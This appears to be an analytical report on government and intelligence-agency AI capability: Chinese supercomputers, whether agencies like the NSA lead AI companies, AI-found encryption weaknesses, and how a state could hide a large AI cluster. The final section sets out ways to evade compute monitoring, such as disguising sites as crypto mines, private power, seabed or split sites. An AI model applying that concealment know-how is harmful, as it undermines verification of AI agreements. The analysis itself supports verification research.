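The designers told Dongarra that they had built LineShine without government funding and so felt free to enter it in the TOP500, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. That is hard to take literally, because the machine is in a national supercomputing centre and a professor at a state university led the team (Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026)). The designers may have meant that no central programme, with its own disclosure rules, had paid for it.

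LineShine's owners also had less to lose than the owners of earlier machines. The Shenzhen centre had been on the US Entity List for five years, and LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so Washington had few parts left to withhold. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, thinks China wanted to convince the world that export controls don't work. The designers haven't named the chip's manufacturer, the detail that would help the US government most. According to Tom's Hardware, one research firm attributes the chip to Huawei.

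*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) shows that every core in the machine has special circuits for multiplying matrices. These circuits are only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, so the slower estimate for a training run the size of Grok 4's, more than three and a half years, is the right one. Each processor does 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's speed, and the whole machine does about 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

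The table compares the three Chinese machines whose 16-bit speed is known with El Capitan, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| Machine | 64-bit peak (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 1.4 | 5.7 | 5,700 | 17 months |
| LineShine | 2.7 | 10.9 | 11,000 | 9 months |
| CNIS | 1.5 | 21.2 | 21,400 | 4 to 5 months |
| El Capitan | 2.8 | 43.7 | 44,000 | 2 months |

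In 16-bit arithmetic, the three Chinese machines together are slower than El Capitan. CNIS never entered the TOP500, but it would be about twice as useful for AI as the Chinese machine that leads the list. Real training might also be slower than the speeds in the table. Zhou and colleagues achieved 36 per cent of the theoretical peak on CNIS and 24 per cent on LineShine, though their calculation used 32-bit arithmetic and was more awkward than training a language model.

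LineShine's Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops confirms that China could build a machine capable of first place, as Dongarra and others had long believed. The score is about twice the figure that outsiders had for OceanLight and Tianhe-3, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because LineShine is a different machine whose development started only in 2023. The flame simulation paper of August 2025 had given readers some warning of LineShine by describing a 256-node pilot system called "LS" with the same LX2 processors.

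Outsiders still don't know LineShine's full size. Zhou and colleagues give 20,480 nodes, the Linpack run used 22,680, and Lockwood lists 23,552. An outsider could therefore be wrong by 15 per cent about the size of a machine that its owners have publicised and Dongarra has inspected in person.

In November 2026 LineShine was still first on the TOP500 list, with an unchanged score. TOP500 noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported, so LineShine's entry had not ended the policy of not disclosing them.

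### How US agencies judged foreign supercomputers in 2012

Intelligence analysts have to make similar estimates, and one of theirs is public. In 2012 several US agencies produced what they called a net assessment, comparing American supercomputing with the rest of the world's. ODNI, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, released it in November 2023 after a freedom of information request.

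A working group of country analysts, technical specialists and defence officials spent two months on research, then organised a three-day meeting with government and industry, partly in classified sessions. Much of the released evidence is ordinary: TOP500 rankings, national spending, scientific publications, the supply of trained people, and whether a country could make its own components. The group sorted countries into leaders, aspirants and outliers. It expected the outliers to follow the others quickly, often for narrow military purposes.

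The group was right that China would challenge American leadership, but too optimistic in thinking the United States knew enough to build an exascale machine by 2018. It also worried that other countries might one day deny the United States the best components, but within a few years the United States was denying them to China. The assessment quotes a Chinese chip designer who predicted in 2011, roughly correctly, that domestic chips would need another decade to meet China's needs.

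The assessment covers only machines built from commercial, off-the-shelf parts, so it would have left out a foreign version of WindsorGreen. In 2012 the analysts could still look up China's best computers in the TOP500. Anyone repeating the assessment in 2026 would have to rely much more on scientific papers, satellite images and spies.

### China's military and security ministry

OceanLight, LineShine and the other machines above are used for science, and they are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence services own. But the services have closer ties to the machines' designers than a reader would guess from the names of the centres.

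In 2019 the US Commerce Department named three organisations leading China's exascale effort: the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi, the National University of Defense Technology (a military university that developed the Tianhe machines) and Sugon. The department said the Jiangnan Institute belonged to the military's 56th Research Institute. In 2011 the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, had identified the 56th as part of the military's signals intelligence department, the nearest Chinese counterpart to the NSA.

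China's military codebreakers therefore seem to have had some of the country's best supercomputer designers in their own organisation. They could have ordered a second OceanLight without a public contract or a foreign supplier, but we don't know whether they did. For AI, such a machine would be equivalent to about 5,700 H100s, so it could hardly give them a secret lead.

What outsiders know about AI in the Chinese military points to modest computing. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's freely available Llama model to handle military intelligence. The model had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers used 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record had 1,000 tokens, a single pass through them would take:

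6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 100,000 × 1,000 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One H100 could do that in under six hours. But researchers publish only what their superiors allow, so this may not be the military's best work.

The Ministry of State Security is harder to assess because it publishes neither a budget nor an inventory of its computers. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that the ministry's officers had asked contractors for an AI system that would instantly compile files on foreigners of interest in Beijing's embassy district. Such a system depends more on access to cameras, phone records and databases than on a huge cluster, so the request does not show how many chips the ministry had.

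### Britain, Russia and Israel

GCHQ doesn't disclose how much computing it has. Its interest in WindsorBlue suggests that it sometimes buys the same codebreaking machines as the NSA. It rents computing for more general work. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Britain's three intelligence agencies would store classified material on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that industry experts thought might be worth £500 million to £1 billion over ten years.

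The methods used for the NSA give a rough range for how many AI chips Britain's intelligence agencies could buy each year. At Colossus's price per chip, a tenth of the largest contract estimate would buy about 400. A tenth of the agencies' joint budget, which was roughly £4 billion a year in the mid-2020s, would buy about 14,000. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the fastest British supercomputer on the public record in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. GCHQ could therefore have the largest AI cluster in the country and still have far fewer chips than a single American company.

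The most specific claim about Russia concerns its armed forces. In the mid-2010s, Russian officials said that the supercomputer at the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow had a speed of 16 petaflops, and that this was far more than the Pentagon's equivalent had. Nobody outside Russia could check this, and the comparison was odd because the US military and weapons laboratories had many computers. If the figure was for 64-bit arithmetic, about 240 H100 chips could now do the same work. In 2021 the internet company Yandex entered a faster machine, with 21.5 petaflops, in the TOP500. Russia's intelligence services don't publish figures for their own computers, and those figures can't be inferred from the military claim.

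Israel offers the clearest example of an intelligence service building its own language model. In March 2025 the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had been developing one from intercepted Palestinian communications, with about 100 billion words of Arabic. The size of the model is unknown. If it had 70 billion parameters and each word made two tokens, training it from scratch would take:

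6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 200 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/250 of the computing used to train GPT-4, and 1,000 H100s could do it in two or three days. The model's value would come almost entirely from the intercepts, which no company could legally collect.

Unit 8200 also depended on an American company for storage. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit kept a huge archive of intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. The following month, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services the unit used.

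## Are intelligence agencies ahead of AI companies or behind them?

Counting chips can't settle who is ahead, because an agency might have discovered something that makes chips less important. The best argument for a hidden lead in AI is that agencies have made such discoveries before, in the mathematics of codes, and kept them secret for years.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because a recipient could publish one key that locked messages and keep secret a different key that unlocked them. Ellis had no practical method, but in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, worked one out in an evening. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from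 their product. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977. Their version, RSA, became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until December 1997.

The NSA's best-known lead over outside researchers involved the American civilian encryption standard of the 1970s. IBM designed the cipher and the NSA reviewed it. Outsiders suspected that the agency had tampered with eight small tables that the cipher uses to scramble data. In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies the differences in the output. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The tables turned out to resist this attack unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith,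 one of IBM's designers, explained that this was because the team had known about the attack by 1974. They had kept quiet, he said, at the NSA's request.

In a smaller case in 1995, the NSA changed one step of SHA, a method it had designed for computing digital fingerprints of files. The agency said the change fixed a flaw but didn't describe it. Three years later, two French cryptographers published an attack on the original version.

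| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA method | 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 (IBM and NSA) | 1990 | at least 16 years |
| Flaw in SHA | 1995 (NSA) | 1998 | 3 years |

There may be many more cases that agencies never disclosed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, but the last American codebreaking successes documented publicly in detail date from the Second World War. Outsiders know almost nothing about what the NSA's mathematicians have achieved since then.

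By about 2006, the NSA was using speech recognition, a branch of AI, in a way that ordinary people could not. Documents that Snowden leaked show that its analysts could search recorded phone calls for spoken words, which they called "Google for Voice". But much of the underlying technology came from open research that the government funded, so the agency's advantage was probably in its recordings and the scale of its system rather than in the science.

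The NSA hires brilliant mathematicians, has a huge budget, never publishes its best work and has surprised everyone before. Some people on internet forums have argued from this that it might be 20 to 30 years ahead in AI, but these facts don't support a lead anywhere near that long.

### Why AI is different

The longest lead in the table is 16 years, and it was in a field where a discovery needed little more than a good idea. An AI model also needs an enormous amount of calculation. If the NSA had been 20 years ahead when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it would have had an equivalent model in 2003. The fastest publicly known computer that year was Japan's Earth Simulator, which did about 36 trillion operations a second. GPT-4's training would have taken it:

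2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s ≈ 5.8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 18,000 years

A 30-year lead would mean that the NSA trained the model in 1993, when its FROSTBURG computer would have needed ten million years for the run. To finish in one year even on a machine like the Earth Simulator, the agency would have needed training methods that cut the computing by a factor of about 18,000. Researchers usually find such savings by running many experiments on large computers.

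Very few people worked on cryptography in the early 1970s. Hardly any universities taught it, and its main academic conference only began in 1981. An agency with a few hundred good mathematicians could therefore employ most of the world's experts. AI is a much larger field, and one conference, NeurIPS, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. The leading AI companies can also pay their best researchers millions of dollars a year, while federal pay rules limit most government specialists to roughly $200,000. The NSA can still attract people who like its problems or want to serve their country, but it can't plausibly employ most of the world's AI experts.

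Cocks worked alone and needed no equipment, so GCHQ could keep his discovery secret by locking up a few pages. A frontier model needs hundreds of specialists, a supply of chips and a great deal of electricity, and any supplier or former employee could reveal the project. An agency would find it harder to keep such a model secret, though not impossible.

A hidden lead in AI is therefore most likely to be a training method, which a small team could discover and write down in a few pages. AI companies also have secret methods, but these haven't lasted long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results. An agency's secrets might last longer because its staff change employers less often and it doesn't sell a product that others can study.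 But outsiders can discover a method independently, and far more of them are working on AI now than were working on cryptography in 1974.

IBM's designers independently discovered differential cryptanalysis, so the NSA's lead of at least 16 years was over academics. That lead lasted partly because IBM agreed to keep the technique secret.

### What people would see if the agencies led

An agency with the best AI would probably use its own model for its hardest work. It might still buy company models for routine tasks, and it would test them to find out what rivals could do with them. But it would have little reason to fight for access to any particular company model.

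The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos is evidence against the idea that intelligence agencies are ahead of AI companies. In 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain threat, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it kept using Mythos. If it had an equally good model of its own, it could have switched to that and avoided an awkward dispute inside its own department. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, which made news because their staff had been relying on it.

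The NSA would have a reason to use Mythos even if its own models were better. It has to know what Mythos can do to foreign and American networks, and it can't learn that by studying a different model. This could explain some of this use, as well as the deputy director's wish for access to "all" models, so that wish is only weak evidence that the agency is behind.

The shortage of chips on classified networks, which the $9 billion request was meant to fix, is better evidence that the agencies are not ahead. A secret project could have had its own hardware, but it would have been odd for the agencies to have one while most of their analysts could not run the newest ChatGPT models properly.

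The CIA describes using a mixture of in-house tools and bought models. Its best-known in-house tool, Osiris, summarises unclassified and commercially available material and answers analysts' follow-up questions. The agency doesn't need to train a frontier model to build this, and banks, newspapers and other companies have built similar tools around models they bought. The CIA could have something much better that it doesn't describe, but a customer of AI companies could build what it has chosen to show.

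In the most important known case of a warning about dangerous AI abilities, developers warned the agencies. If the agencies were ahead, one would also expect knowledge to flow mainly from them to the companies, including warnings about dangerous abilities that developers had not yet found.

### How companies found weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration about encryption since the summer of 2026. VandeHei reports that they warned the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. They hadn't cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. It isn't clear whether they meant compute to carry out an attack or compute for models to keep looking for a better one.

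Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later confirmed in a joint statement that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods used online, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The problem is the mathematics behind those methods, so fixing faulty software would not solve it. Both companies reported their findings to the government.

Several news organisations reported that the NSA then asked the companies to stop. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused their cryptography research and that Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the Reuters article as carried by Geo News. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among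 other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

Faisal (2026), citing the New York Times in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. This suggests the NSA still saw some value in what the companies' researchers could do. It would have had less reason to let them continue at all if it already had a better system for the same work.

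Rumours reached the public in late November. On 30 November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had no inside knowledge, pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result can be major news to specialists without letting anyone read real messages. The same day, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, and people soon confused it with the secret findings. Outside experts judged the published research interesting but harmless to cryptography in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to it.

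On 2 December, the NSA publicly told owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the companies had already given private warnings. The NSA added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. In its press release, quoted in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency credited AI companies with the "recent discoveries".

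The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

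Anthropic and OpenAI published their own statement on 5 December. They planned to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They withheld their methods and exact timelines, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. But they defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

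According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was also considering a rule that would let it see significant findings first, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. One of the sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind America's. Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

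On 8 December the NSA objected to the accounts of a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it would not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The agency could have asked for a pause in one narrow field and still deny that it is slowing AI. Reuters, the New York Times and Axios all reported a request, so there very probably was one.

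### What "broken" could mean

Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly said which encryption is weak, but Soghoian collected the clues. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance that there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Valsorda and Schneier both point to 256-bit elliptic curves, but Valsorda was working from public documents and Schneier relied on a single source.

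In elliptic-curve cryptography, a user combines a secret number with a fixed point on a curve to get another point, which the user publishes. Computing the new point is easy, but recovering the secret number from it is very hard. For a 256-bit curve, the best published general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack needs clearly fewer steps than this, even if nobody could carry it out. The table shows how long attacks with different numbers of steps would take on the device from the earlier key-testing example, which does a trillion steps a second. Real times would be longer, because a step on an elliptic curve takes more work than testing a key.

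| Steps in the attack | One device | A million devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best published) | 10¹⁹ years | 10¹³ years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38,000 years | two weeks |

The official statements are consistent with an attack that takes 2⁸⁰ steps, which would let a rich agency read selected messages. They are also consistent with one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be among the most famous results in the history of cryptography but too slow for any spy to use.

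If the attack is close to practical, the NSA may be better placed to use it than the companies that found it. The standard attack on an elliptic curve splits into pieces that many processors can work on separately, so it suits special-purpose devices such as WindsorGreen. The new attack could suit them too if it splits up in the same way.

### Did the NSA already know?

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) says he thinks it did. He starts from a list of approved methods that the NSA published in 2015. The list dropped the elliptic curve P-256 and required a larger one, P-384, which would take about 2¹⁹² steps to break, but it allowed versions of RSA that would take only about 2¹²⁸. The NSA also advised suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, citing progress in quantum computing. Wang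 finds this reason unconvincing because a large quantum computer would break RSA too.

Wang also asks why the NSA's new guidance still allows P-384 as a temporary fallback. An agency that had only recently learned of a surprising attack would worry that someone might soon extend it to larger curves, while one that had studied the attack for eleven years could be more confident that this wouldn't happen. Wang's last point is that the NSA and GCHQ had opposed combining elliptic curves with the new post-quantum methods, which makes sense if they thought the curves added little protection.

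Most of these oddities have ordinary explanations. The NSA's previous list had two tiers, with P-256 for Secret information and P-384 for Top Secret, and the 2015 list kept only the upper tier. It also dropped AES-128 and kept AES-256, although nobody thinks the NSA had a practical attack on AES-128. The agency said it brought back RSA because older equipment would stay in use longer than planned. It may have included the fallback simply because it had no other approved list to offer. It is still a little strange that the NSA told owners of classified systems to hurry if it was sure P-384 was safe, since they should already have stopped using P-256.

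The companies' remark that the weaknesses "have always existed" doesn't show whether an agency already knew about them, because the same is true of every mathematical fact. The request for a pause doesn't show this either, since an agency would want to contain the discovery whether it had just been surprised by it or had been using the attack in secret for years. The safest answer is Soghoian's, that only people with access to classified information can say.

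If Wang is right, though, the NSA had a lead of at least eleven years in one area of mathematics, comparable to its lead in differential cryptanalysis. It would have found the weakness by 2015, before anyone had a language model that could do research mathematics, so the discovery would be evidence about its mathematicians and not about its AI. Two companies with general-purpose models would also have independently discovered one of the agency's best-kept secrets. Such long leads would be harder to keep now, but Wang goes too far in arguing that AI has put an end to secrets in mathematics, since the companies' models may have missed many other things the NSA knows.

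### Early access as a lead

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

Thirty days is short compared with the precedents in cryptography, but it matters more in AI. If Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, thirty days is a third of that gap. In a month, a capable model could help the NSA find flaws in foreign software before the owners could use the same model to find and fix them. The NSA could also look for flaws in American systems and have repairs ready on the day the model is released. The government hasn't published the terms of the framework, so outsiders don't know whether the agencies may use the models for spying during that month or only test them.

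The agencies' lead is over the public and foreign governments, not over the companies. An Anthropic model from August 2026 was still unreleased in early December, so the company's researchers could have been working with it for more than three months. Under the order alone, the NSA might not have seen it yet. In practice the agency seems to get some information much earlier, and VandeHei says it occasionally slows the release of a model. He describes it as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to find weaknesses in top models by attacking them. This makes it good at testing models, but it could still depend entirely on the companies for the models it tests.

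Access to findings may be worth more than access to models. If Anthropic's pause dates from October, the NSA must have known something about the weaknesses by then. The public got a vague warning on 2 December and still didn't know a week later which systems to worry about. The NSA would therefore have had a lead of at least a month over everyone except the companies and the people they briefed. With a formal right to a first look, it would get such a lead every time a company found something important.

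The companies' new safeguards could widen the gap between the AI tools available to the NSA and those available to everyone else. If Anthropic and OpenAI stop their public models from helping with attacks on encryption but give the NSA a version that will help, the agency would have a tool that nobody else could buy. It would then be ahead in what it could do with AI, though still behind the companies in building it. Neither company has said it will do this.

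### Secret data as a lead

Agencies also have data that no company can get: intercepted messages, reports from human sources, stolen documents and decades of unpublished work on ciphers. An agency could take a finished model and train it further on this material, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did with Arabic conversations for its own model. The computing would be modest. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and ten billion tokens of secret text, it comes to:

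6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do this in about 17 hours. The agency would need a copy of the model on its own classified computers, which would require a company's cooperation unless the model was freely available.

A model trained this way would contain information that no public model has. It might recognise a foreign officer's writing style, or the quirks of a cipher machine that nobody outside the agency has heard of. If the NSA's archive contains attacks that academics never discovered, the agency could also use the model to try to build on them. Outsiders can't test whether this would work.

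But private data doesn't necessarily make a model better at reasoning. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained partly on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special access to those archives, beat it on several tests of financial language. The comparison is imperfect because Bloomberg's data was less unusual than the NSA's. Still, an agency that trained an old model on its secrets could easily find that a company's newest model did better on everything except those secrets. The agency would have to repeat the training with each new model, so it would keep depending on the companies.

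### Would a secret programme leave the same signs?

Someone could accept everything above and still suspect a hidden lead. A very secret project would keep its model away from ordinary analysts, who would go on using Mythos and complaining about chips. The officials who asked for $9 billion might not know about it. The NSA's leaders would still ask the companies for access because not asking would look strange. Governments have kept this kind of secret before. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president.

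This objection weakens the evidence from the CIA's public descriptions and the deputy director's remarks, which would be easy to fake. The Mythos dispute and the chip request are harder to explain away. A secret model would do the NSA little good if its own hackers and codebreakers couldn't use it, and if they could, they would have had less need for Mythos. In the Second World War, Britain carefully hid its success against Enigma but still used the decoded messages to fight the war.

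A rough calculation shows how far the objection goes. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency secretly has the best AI. Suppose also that the record of 2025 and 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of looking as it does if there is no such lead, and a 30 per cent chance if there is one, because good cover is difficult. The odds of a lead then fall from 1 to 9 to:

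(1 × 0.3) : (9 × 0.9) = 1 : 27, or slightly under 4 per cent

If the cover is perfect, both chances are 90 per cent and the answer stays at 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and someone else could reasonably choose others, but even perfect cover can't raise the answer above the starting point. A record that would look the same with or without a secret lead isn't evidence for one, so a believer needs some other reason to start with a high figure.

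People who suspect that intelligence agencies are secretly ahead in AI usually cite precedents from cryptography. Those precedents justify taking seriously the possibility that an agency has made a single secret mathematical discovery, but they are a poor reason to expect a secret frontier model. GCHQ could keep Cocks's method in a safe. A frontier model would be harder to hide because it would need tens of thousands of chips and a building with enough power to run them.

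## Could a state build or take over a large AI cluster without being noticed?

xAI's Colossus, as it stood in early 2025 with 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware, makes a good test case. A cluster that size is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100 equivalents, 237 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $9.0 billion. Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images, regulatory filings and the chips available to Google. Outsiders can therefore measure such a site when nobody is trying to hide it. A state that did want to hide one would have to deal with several kinds of trace.

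### Chip orders

Very few companies make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The paper argues that a secret chip factory is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex.

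The chip's designer, TSMC and whoever builds the servers would all know about an order for 200,000 chips. The US government could easily hide it from the public by buying through a cloud company and asking the suppliers to keep quiet. Hiding it from a rival intelligence service would be harder, since one informant at one supplier might be enough to reveal it. A Chinese agency would have to use Chinese chips or smuggle American ones.

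But such orders are becoming less conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships enough computing power for a cluster the size of Colossus about every nine days.

### Electricity

The local utility and the grid operator would both notice a new customer using 300 megawatts. They could also estimate how much calculation it did. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose converting a data centre's energy use into operations. With Colossus's chips, at 1.5 kilowatts each and 40 per cent utilisation, ninety days at full power gives:

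300 × 10⁶ W × 7,800,000 s ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁵ joules

2.3 × 10¹⁵ J × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ 1,500 W) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

But electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, including single sites of up to 500 megawatts. A state could disguise its cluster as a mine at almost no extra cost, though an inspection inside the building would expose it.

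A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. One or two such plants could run the cluster without a grid connection. If they cost $10 a watt, roughly what new nuclear power stations have cost in Western countries, they would add about $3 billion to the cluster's cost.

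### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the fans.

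One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which standard industry conversions turn into:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts

Some estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI thinks each estimate has an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

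The equipment is also not always visible. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space. A state could build underground, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Removing 300 megawatts of heat with river water that warms by ten degrees would take about seven cubic metres a second, and an infrared camera might pick up the warm plume. A better place to hide would be next to a nuclear power station, which already has large power lines and discards about twice as much energy in heat as it delivers in electricity.

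*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a frontier-scale cluster on the seabed might be completely hidden once running, but that satellite monitoring of fabrication yards and cable-laying ships would probably reveal it during construction or maintenance. The main obstacle is repairs, since large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

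### Builders and researchers

Construction is harder to hide than operation because it takes longer and involves more people. Free satellite images show when someone clears land but are too coarse to show what goes up on it. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched the county for newly cleared land and identified the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Local permits can be harder to recognise, and Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data centre* warns residents that such a project may appear in documents as "data processing" or a "technology campus".

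A government building on its own land could avoid many of these permits and restrict the airspace, but it couldn't stop satellites from photographing the site. Its best option would probably be to build an ordinary-looking data centre openly and lie about who uses it. Epoch AI says that even when it has analysed a site perfectly, it sometimes doesn't know who is using the chips.

The researchers may be the hardest part to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because the leading companies already keep much of their research secret. But if a few hundred specialists left those companies within months and stopped answering questions about their work, their former colleagues would notice. Koopmanschap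 and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which include monitoring where researchers work.

### Splitting the cluster into smaller sites

A state could spread the chips over many small sites instead of building one conspicuous one. The table shows how many small sites it would need for 200,000 H100s, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of such sites.

| Chips per site | Power per site | What is visible outside | Sites needed |
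|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 300 megawatts | Large cooling plant, generators and substation | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, unusual on such a small building | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 200 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 2,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is concealing them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The threshold comes from a single study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The only data centres it missed in its sample were four below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

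To train a model across small sites, the state would need methods that exchange updates between chips much less often than usual, and these are largely unproven for frontier models. It would also need more people. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a network of tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site for setup and repairs, and any technician might report the operation.

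### Hidden from whom?

A government can keep a large programme secret from its own legislature while its main rival finds out about it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. The public didn't know about it, and most members of Congress voted for the money without being told what it was for. Soviet intelligence knew about the project from spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

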